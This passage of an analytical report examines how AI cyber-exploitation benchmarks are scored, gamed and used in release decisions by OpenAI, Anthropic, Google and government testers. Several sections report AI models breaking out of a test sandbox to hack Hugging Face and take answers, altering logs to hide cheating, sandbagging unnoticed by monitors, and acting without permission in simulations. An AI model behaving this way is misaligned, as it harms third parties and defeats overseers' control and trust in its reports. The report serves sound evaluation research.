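| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
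| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Together the models captured 575 flags, 206 of them (36%) by an unintended route. Counting only intended exploits changes how the models compare. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% on intended exploits but only 8% on flags. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look similar on intended exploits, but Opus 4.6 captured twice as many flags.

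Wang and colleagues read some of the transcripts. Most often, a model studying the intended flaw found a more useful one nearby, such as a weaker input check. Less often, the model concluded that the intended flaw was unexploitable and searched the rest of the program, in a few cases by running its own fuzzing.

Whether the number of flags or the smaller number of intended exploits better measures danger depends on the target. If a company runs an outdated program with five flaws, an attacker can use any one of them, so the number of flags is the better guide. But if the company installs every patch promptly and someone discovers a single new flaw, the attacker has to exploit that one, and the number of intended exploits is a better measure of the risk. It is also the right number for a software maker deciding how urgently to fix a particular flaw.

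The number of flags can overstate a model's skill in two ways. First, ExploitGym's programs are old versions, and a model's training data may describe other flaws in them that have since become public. The count also includes attempts that merely reproduce a public exploit, which the judge is supposed to reject. Second, many of the ordinary programs come from the same projects, and all the V8 tasks involve versions of one engine, so a model might capture several flags with much the same exploit. To separate discovery from recall and repetition, someone would have to identify each unintended flaw and look for it in public records.

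A program can verify a flag, though, while a model has to judge whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues report both counts for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and the flag counts are more reliable because Claude alone judged those attempts. For the other five models, the two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed on 294 of the 313 flag captures (94%). People cannot always tell which flaw an exploit used either, and the researchers dropped one of the 59 attempts in their trial because both human reviewers were unsure.

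Running each exploit on a patched copy of the program, as in the Firefox test, would reduce the reliance on a judge but not remove it. A patch can shift the program's memory layout and break an exploit that doesn't use the intended flaw.

### Answers taken from other systems

The simplest way to pass without an exploit is to find the answer. In four of the Cybench attempts in CAISI's logs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, the model searched the internet and solved the challenge with a published flag or walkthrough. Agents also found a flag that someone had left in a configuration file by mistake. These cases made up about 0.3% of the Cybench logs, and blocking internet access would have prevented the searches.

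A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had turned off many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the test environment had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had nevertheless reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July.

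The break-in did not improve the models' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the correct flag, because they could work it out from the benchmark's public code. They carried on because they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

A correct flag from one of these runs is therefore no evidence that the model exploited anything. ExploitGym creates a new flag for each run so that nobody can copy an old one, but this protects the test only if the flag is generated from something secret. CVE-Bench 2.0 also generates its secrets during the run, from a number that the tester can set, so an agent that knew the number and the code might be able to calculate the secrets.

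The missing check may also explain why OpenAI's June score for GPT-5.5 was about twice the original. If the June test used the same grader as the July test, it counted every flag, whether or not the model had used the intended flaw.

Tasks that may be impossible made the problem worse. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in the messages they left each other. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to break the rules the longer they worked. Including tasks with no known solution in a benchmark thus gives a persistent model a reason to look for another way to score. OpenAI plans to make more use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

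A private data set of answers is only as secure as the company that hosts it. Reference solutions are safest where no system connected to the test can reach them, even indirectly. ExploitGym had less to steal than many benchmarks, because nobody has written exploits for all of its tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public data set. Even if the copy was online only briefly, the benchmark's builders can no longer be sure that future models won't train on it.

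Although the scores were invalid, the models had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in systems that two companies were using, which is stronger evidence of hacking ability than capturing a flag from a test container.

### How common cheating is, and how to detect it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often models try to cheat in its security tests, where they must find a flag in a simulated environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. An AI monitor read the full record of each attempt and marked possible violations.

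The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in some of their attempts. GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 14.1% of attempts (67 of 475), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%). The true rates are probably higher, because the monitor can miss cases. The more capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's ability.

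The rates measure attempts to cheat, most of which probably fail. CAISI also found that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, for instance, every model it examined had tried to guess a flag, but none guessed correctly. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing a capability score, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected their published results.

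One of AISI's cases resembles the July incident on a smaller scale. A setup mistake had made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and this set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI believes it could have worked against weaker defences.

Asking models whether they cheated is unreliable, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

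The remaining evidence is the record of what the model did, which testers have to keep where the model cannot change it. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes models that tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that an automated grader would not notice the cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

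## How much do test conditions change a score?

Even when every recorded success is genuine, a score reflects how a model performed under particular conditions. The harness, the budget, the number of attempts and how often the model refuses the task can all raise or lower the score, and the number of tasks determines how precise it is. Some of these effects are large enough to change which of two models scores higher.

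### One model or a hundred agents

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that MDASH, its system for finding vulnerabilities, had scored 88.45% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI can reproduce known crashes in C and C++ programs. The next entry on the leaderboard had 83.1%. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) doesn't name that entry, but GeekWire's *Microsoft’s multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic’s Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* identifies it as Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic reports a matching 83% for Claude Mythos Preview.

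MDASH has more than 100 specialised agents, which run on several models. Some search the code for possible flaws, others argue for and against each finding, and others write inputs to prove that a flaw is real. Microsoft used CyberGym's standard level of information and only generally available models. It concludes that the system around the models contributed substantially to the result.

That is probably true, but the comparison cannot show how much, because the models and the harness both changed. Mythos Preview was not on general release, so MDASH's models were probably weaker individually, and the five-point gap may understate what the harness added. But a hundred agents can do far more work on a task than one can, so some of the gain may come from a larger budget. To separate these effects, someone would have to run the same models alone and inside MDASH, with the same total budget.

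Microsoft later rebuilt MDASH and tested it with the same models. The score rose eight points to 96.5%, which Microsoft credits to the new design (*Beyond the benchmark*, 2026). However, this score counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the intended one. The May announcement mentions no such rule, so a looser count may explain part of the rise.

Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 tasks that the rebuilt system had failed. The best combination, with GPT-5.5-Cyber writing the inputs, solved 23 of them. Microsoft projects a score of 98.1%, assuming this combination would also solve every task the older models had solved. This estimate is too generous to the newer models, because the older models might also have solved some of the 52 tasks if given a second attempt.

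The MDASH harness did nearly as well when a small Microsoft model did most of the work and GPT-5.4 handled the hardest parts. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports a score of 95.95% for this setup. If Microsoft used the same tasks and counting rule, MDASH solved only nine fewer tasks than before. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* reports a cost half that of leading models.

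Some of MDASH's failures came mainly from mismatches with the test setup rather than from difficulty finding flaws. In the May test, it sometimes prepared an input for one fuzzing tool when the task required another tool's format. In the later test, some inputs crashed MDASH's own copy of a program but not the benchmark's copy, because the two had been built differently.

### The same model in three harnesses

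ExploitBench, the test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, shows the effect of the harness more clearly because Lee and Brumley ran the same model, GPT-5.5, in three harnesses. The table shows on how many flaws GPT-5.5 reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

| Harness | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution | Average cost per run |
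|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| The benchmark's own, with extra prompts | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

GPT-5.5 did better on most measures with Codex CLI than with the benchmark's own plain harness, at a fifth of the cost. Neither alternative harness brought its results close to those of Mythos Preview, which achieved code execution on 18 flaws with the plain harness. On this benchmark, a better harness helped most with the middle stages of an exploit.

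The harness sent an extra prompt if the model had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, when it had used 75% of its turns, and if it tried to stop early. With these prompts, the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, reversing their ranking. The prompts may not fully explain Gemini's drop, because its runs also had about three times as many connection failures in this variant, which ended them early.

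Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 flaws without the prompts and 16 with them. Cheng and colleagues give a combined total of 21, so it must have exploited 13 flaws in both variants, five only without the prompts and three only with them. The difference between five and three could easily be due to chance. The total of 21 also comes from six runs per flaw instead of three, so it is not comparable with another model's score from a single variant.

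### Limits on time and turns

ExploitBench's timings show that a time limit could heavily penalise a model with slow servers. GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both needed a little over 140 turns on average before a submission first ran the patched code. This took GLM about half an hour and Gemini almost four hours. A few very slow runs probably inflate Gemini's average, but a two-hour limit would have ended those runs before the model had tried to exploit anything. Lee and Brumley note that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models completed about eight times as many turns as others.

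Limiting turns avoids this problem but also favors some models. In ExploitBench, the amount of text per turn varied about threefold between models, so a limit of 300 turns allows some models much more reasoning than others.

A limit on run length can change the gap between two models, whatever unit the limit uses. Longer runs widened Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym but narrowed GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench. OpenAI observes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, which may be why it benefited from the extra turns.

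### One attempt or any of several

Some benchmarks report how often a single attempt succeeds, and others count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt could therefore score 20% by the first method and about 83% (1 − 0.8^8) by the second with eight attempts.

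In practice, repeated attempts at a task are not independent, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model always solves 20 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 80, its success rate is 20% whether it gets one attempt per task or eight. The model's misconceptions and any fault in the test's setup also carry over from one attempt to the next.

ExploitBench's results show how much the number of attempts affects a score. Lee and Brumley report both the number of flaws for which a model reached a stage in at least one of three runs and the number of individual runs that reached it. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the number of successful runs out of 123 would predict the number of flaws.

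| Model and stage | Share of single runs | Share of flaws, any of three runs | Expected if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, control inside the sandbox | 80% | 85% | 99% |
| Mythos Preview, control outside the sandbox | 33% | 51% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, control inside the sandbox | 25% | 32% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, control inside the sandbox | 20% | 29% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, control inside the sandbox | 17% | 24% | 43% |

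Extra runs helped every time, but much less than the formula predicts. So nobody can reliably convert a one-attempt score into an eight-attempt score, or the reverse, without results for each task.

Later attempts can also benefit from earlier ones. CyberEvolver revises its agent after each failure, so its success rate after 16 attempts on CVE-Bench reflects learning during the test as well as luck.

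Cheng and colleagues gave each model eight attempts to exploit each of the 12 recently attacked smart contracts in SCONE-bench. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. This is a strong result, but a model with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt would be expected to exploit about ten of the 12 at least once in eight attempts.

The right measure depends on the attack. Someone who can test exploits on a private copy of a program can keep trying until one works, so success in any of several attempts is a reasonable guide to whether they will end up with an exploit. Against a real target, a failed attempt may crash the program or alert its owner. Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers may have only one chance there, which makes reliability valuable.

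A fair comparison also requires the same number of attempts for each model. Lee and Brumley had five runs per flaw for the four Claude models but used only three of those runs in the main results, because the other models had only three.

### Refusals

Safeguards can lower a model's score on tasks it is able to do. Public models usually have both external filters that block certain requests and training that makes the model itself refuse. OpenAI's filters lowered GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym in this way.

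Developers usually measure hacking ability with safeguards reduced, because they need to know what a person could do with the model after getting around them, partly to decide how strong the safeguards have to be. Government testers do the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled safeguards when it tested two OpenAI models on a simulated network, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the models with safeguards in place.

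Turning off the filters may not be enough. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits:

| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol complied, because the model itself still refused. The table measures how often models complied and doesn't show whether their answers worked. Without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly everything in OpenAI's set of requests, yet it outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench with 300 turns. One likely reason for the difference is that a benchmark task in an isolated environment looks more like legitimate research than a request to attack a live system does.

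OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to improve its skills and to refuse less. A specialised model can therefore outscore an ordinary one partly because it refuses fewer tasks. In a test of finding flaws in web applications without the source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and GPT-6 Astra 32.0%, according to 凤凰网. If Astra refused some tasks, the eight-point gap overstates the difference in skill.

Publishing the number of refusals would let readers calculate how much they could have changed the score. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and refused 36. Its score is 6.0% if the refusals count as failures, and would have been at most 10.0% if it had refused none. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 6.3%, but this assumes they were about as hard as the others.

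Unwillingness is harder to count when a model underperforms without openly refusing. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this on safety research and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The result looks like an ordinary failure, so a low refusal count does not prove that a model performed as well as it could.

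Training a model to respect the limits of a task could also lower its score if the benchmark counts flags captured by forbidden routes, because the model would be less likely to use those routes. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted scope in 99.93% of OpenAI's test cases without any special safety instructions, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor.

### How many tasks, and from where

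Five successes on 40 tasks, roughly the best zero-day result on CVE-Bench at its launch, is a rate of 12.5%. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* on *n* tasks is the Wilson method, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 40 tasks, the interval runs from about 5.5% to 26%. The same rate on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks would give an interval of about 10.9% to 14.3%. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so 38 times as many tasks make it about six times narrower.

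A set of 1,507 tasks is too small to reliably rank models that score within a point or two of each other. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compares scores of 85.6% and 83.8%. Assuming independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to +4.4 points, so the order could be due to chance. MDASH's 5.35-point lead in May has an interval of about 2.9 to 7.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

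Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise. For example, if GPT-5.5-Cyber solved every task that Mythos 5 solved and 27 more, the evidence for its lead would be strong. If it instead solved 127 tasks that Mythos 5 failed and failed 100 that Mythos 5 solved, the same 27-task lead could well be due to chance.

These intervals are also too narrow because they assume that tasks are independent. CyberGym's tasks come from 188 projects, an average of eight each. A model that can build a valid video file for one FFmpeg task can probably do so for another, so the second result adds less information than a result from a new project would.

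Statisticians allow for correlation between results from the same project with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per project and *ρ* is the correlation. If *m* were 8 and *ρ* were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. The 1,507 tasks would then be equivalent to about 628 independent ones, and the interval around 12.5% would widen to about 10.1% to 15.3%. Projects of unequal size would usually widen it further.

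All the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are in the V8 engine. Adding more V8 vulnerabilities would measure a model's skill against V8 more precisely, but would reveal little about its skill against other software.

### What a report has to state

Two scores are comparable only if the conditions match or if someone has measured the effect of the difference. A report should therefore state at least the following:

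| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, the reasoning setting, and any other models that took part |
| Harness | Its name and version, the tools it provides, and any prompts it sends during a run |
| Information and defences | Whether the model received a description, patch or PoC, and which of the target's defences were on |
| Budget | The limits on turns, text, time and money, and how many runs reached them |
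| Attempts | The number per task, the average success rate, and the rate for any of *k* attempts |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and how many tasks the model refused or abandoned |
| Success rule | Whether a different flaw counts, and who or what decides |
| Tasks | The benchmark version, the number of tasks, any exclusions, and how many projects they come from |

Publishing the result of every attempt on every task is even more useful, because other researchers can then apply a different success rule, match the number of attempts or account for tasks that come from the same project. Lee and Brumley have released the transcripts of the public models' runs on ExploitBench, along with the code and the test environments.

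## Do the scores tell developers and governments what a model could do to real software?

Developers use benchmark scores to help decide who may use a model and how closely to guard it, but they seldom rely on the scores alone. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their models search current software for unknown flaws or turn new patches into exploits, and governments run their own tests. The results also help check the benchmarks, because a useful benchmark score should predict which models do well in these other tests.

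### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023, ties safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, the top two of which are High and Critical. The wording for High below follows OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), and that for Critical follows its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). "Zero-day" has its ordinary meaning here, not the one used in benchmarks.

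| Level | A model reaches it if it can do either of these things |
|---|---|
| High | Develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
| Critical | Find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal |

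Neither definition names a benchmark or a pass mark, so OpenAI has to judge what its test results imply. In December 2025, it announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High, after its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Using scores as an early warning is sensible even though the test is imperfect, because a false alarm leads only to some extra preparation.

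GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, but OpenAI did not raise the model's rating above High because the model could not attack a hardened target from start to finish without help.

OpenAI first considered a Critical rating for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It paused any internal work on Astra if that work did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work for risky actions. It also delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

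The short delay ended on 3 September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and announced a broad release the same day. Nine months earlier, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. The rating led OpenAI to encrypt stored copies of the model, require new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and monitor customers' tool-using sessions for misaligned behaviour. The rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, but the release decision also depends on how well OpenAI thinks the safeguards work.

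### The evidence for rating GPT-6 Cyber Critical

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, is a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. Its Critical rating was unsurprising. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI had already given Astra that rating and found that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most security tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) and Riley describe the main results that OpenAI published with the model:

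| Evidence | Result | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber | Benchmark of known flaws |
| Linux kernel | 948 vulnerabilities exploited, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Search of current software |
| Firefox | 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and 30 known flaws shown to be more severe than previously reported | Search of current software |
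| OpenAI's own challenges | No success against fully hardened targets | Private test |
| Tests by the security company Irregular | Broadly comparable with Astra, but stronger on long tasks with many steps | Private test by an outside company |

Only one of the five is a score on a published benchmark. ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw and a PoC, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find flaws, which the Critical threshold requires. The searches of Linux and Firefox are much better evidence of that ability. Mozilla, not OpenAI, rated the severity of the Firefox flaws, but a high rating does not mean the model wrote a working exploit.

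The failures against fully hardened targets seem to conflict with the rating, because both parts of the Critical definition mention hardened systems. OpenAI appears to resolve this in its short explanation of Astra's rating, where it writes that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage. That matches the part of the definition about zero-day exploits. A standard Linux installation has several defences switched on and could reasonably count as hardened, even if OpenAI's most difficult targets have more.

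The definition does not specify how many defences a hardened system needs, or how many systems count as "many", so two careful companies could rate the same results differently. Erring towards Critical was probably right, because too low a rating would leave a dangerous model with weaker protection.

Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating and similar skills, but OpenAI released Astra broadly and restricted GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers, who by default can send API requests only from approved networks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the restriction to concern that the model could make attacks much more powerful if misused. The difference in access presumably reflects which requests each model is trained to refuse more than what it is able to do.

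A capability rating also does not measure how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* highlights independent tests that OpenAI reported in Astra's system card but left out of its launch announcement. In simulations, Astra tried to attack open-source maintainers and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and continued without receiving it. Exploitation scores would not reveal this behavior, which matters to anyone deciding whether to give the model access to a real network.

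### How Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026 over its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It could no longer use contest challenges to distinguish the model from Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on general release. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on tests against real software and kept Mythos Preview off general release.

Comparing the two models shows how much the choice of test matters. The ExploitGym and patch results in the table came out after Anthropic made its decision.

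| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym, of 898 vulnerabilities | 15 | 157 |
| Exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches | 1 | 8 |
| Working exploits in Anthropic's earlier Firefox experiment | 2 | 181 |

The contest score shows no difference, and CyberGym, which counts crashes, shows a modest one. The tests that require a working exploit show at least an eightfold gap. Epoch AI's review likewise found that the model's main advantage was in exploit development.

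Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts in Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, but it kept using the same two flaws, so the high count mostly shows how reliably it could exploit them. ExploitGym's gap of about ten to one is a better guide to how many more flaws the model could exploit.

Anthropic also reported that some of its engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is at least as important to a release decision as a score, because it bears on who could use the model to write exploits. But it is only an anecdote, and a proper test would give the same task to many beginners and count how many succeeded with and without the model.

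Anthropic has since moved from a single restricted programme to graded access. Riley reports that it rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three tiers in October.

### Google and the governments

Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses thresholds, called critical capability levels. Like the other two companies, Google has released a strong model in stages. Riley reports that Google offered Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted security defenders when it launched the model in September 2026.

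The US government has directly influenced at least one release. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), officials asked for a limited preview, so OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government which partners were taking part. Although OpenAI had rated the models High, it would otherwise have been willing to release them more widely.

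The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on standalone challenges and on simulated networks, including a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. A network test covers parts of an intrusion that an exploitation benchmark leaves out, such as deciding which machine to attack next and using what the model finds on one machine to enter another. It can also record how many steps a model completed, so partial attacks are informative too.

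Simulated networks may not stay difficult for long. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could both solve its Zero Energy network with their safeguards disabled. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every network attack simulation among the company's shorter challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a 94% success rate. On vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

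Astra scored 52% on evasion, which means avoiding detection, and Sol scored 51%. Skill at exploitation had improved without a matching improvement in stealth. A government that looked only at exploitation scores would miss this difference, which affects how well ordinary monitoring might work against an AI attacker.

Irregular also runs FrontierCyber, a set of harder challenges. Each solved challenge represents a successful attack on a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular reports the success rate of whichever harness worked best, which reduces the risk of underestimating a model because of a poor harness. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

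These results also rank Astra above Sol, but they suggest a larger gap than the benchmarks do. Astra's score is 1.3 times Sol's on ExploitBench, 1.4 times on ExploitGym and 2.5 times on FrontierCyber. The ratios differ partly because Astra reached ExploitBench's ceiling and partly because FrontierCyber has harder tasks. The ratio between two models' scores tends to be larger when the weaker one solves very little.

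A model can score higher than an older one without posing a new danger. Irregular noted that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found in its tests. The useful comparison for a decision about GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore with what people could already do using GPT-5.5.

### Recent patches as a check on the ranking

Anthropic's study of recent patches, by Xiao and colleagues, resembles ordinary attacks more closely than most benchmarks do. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and eight from 21 Windows patches, all for flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff.

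How quickly a model writes exploits matters as well as how many it completes. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that Mythos Preview needed about 12 hours for all eight Firefox exploits. It finished the first within an hour of the patch appearing in Firefox's public code, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the corrected browser. On Windows, the model finished its eight exploits within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, while updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices. Most of the benchmarks report only whether a model succeeded within a limit, so they do not show whether an exploit would be ready before the patch reaches users.

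The study supports the benchmarks' main finding about Anthropic's models, that Mythos Preview is far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. On the same 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each. A gap of eight to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

The numbers are too small to rank the other models. One lucky attempt could have put Opus 4.6 level with Opus 4.8. The Windows crash results do not separate them well either, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each triggered 13 of the 21 flaws and Opus 4.8 triggered 15.

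### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's Linux study was much larger, and the model had to find the flaws itself. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes a series of agents. Scout agents chose parts of the kernel's code that looked worth examining, and analyst agents searched them for mistakes. Triage agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine. Exploit agents tried to turn the confirmed flaws into exploits that worked against modern defences, and the system drafted patches for people to review.

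Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the results of the October run at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws examined | 2,308 |
| Vulnerabilities reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities exploited | 948 |

The last two numbers differ because several exploits can depend on the same mistake. OpenAI counted distinct vulnerabilities after examining the variants and the fixes they needed. The virtual machines ran a standard version of Linux with its protections on. All 948 allowed local privilege escalation, which means someone with limited access to a computer could gain full control of it.

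The system exploited 55% of the vulnerabilities it had reproduced, close to GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% on ExploitGym. The similarity is probably a coincidence. Researchers chose the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, and some may be impossible to exploit, whereas the agents in the Linux study chose where to look and could favour code where a mistake was likely to help an attacker.

The comparison between models is more informative. OpenAI had run the same research harness in July with GPT-5.6 Sol:

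| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Cyber, October |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct vulnerabilities exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Total cost | $513,690 | About $1.21 million |
| Cost per exploited vulnerability | About $3,095 | $1,279 |

GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many vulnerabilities as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its run cost 2.4 times as much, so it exploited about 2.4 times as many per dollar. With a larger budget, Sol would probably have found new flaws more and more slowly rather than at the same rate, in which case the per-dollar figure understates the improvement. GPT-6 Cyber was also tested on a kernel with three more months of fixes.

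The two models again rank in the same order as on the benchmarks. GPT-6 Cyber's ExploitGym score was about 1.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, though the two tests differed slightly. A small advantage at each stage of a long process could produce the much larger ratio on Linux. For example, a model that was 1.6 times as good at each of three stages (finding flaws, reproducing them and exploiting them) would produce about four times as many exploits (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 4.1).

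The study also suggests that the model did more than repeat published methods. OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. An ExploitGym score cannot show whether a technique is new, because the exploit earns the same flag either way.

The models' developers ran both the patch and Linux studies and chose the software, harness and budget. Each company tested only its own models. The studies therefore support the benchmarks' rankings among Anthropic's models and among OpenAI's, but do not show whether Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 or by how much. To find out, an outside group would need to test both companies' models with the same budget on the same current software.

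### Why the scores may overstate the danger

Most exploitation benchmarks begin after some of the hardest work is done. ExploitGym supplies a flaw and a PoC, and the patch study supplied the fix. Good results under these conditions don't show that a model can find a flaw to exploit. This was a serious limitation when models could do little without a description. It matters much less now that GPT-6 Cyber has found its own flaws in Linux and Firefox, two of the most closely examined programs in the world.

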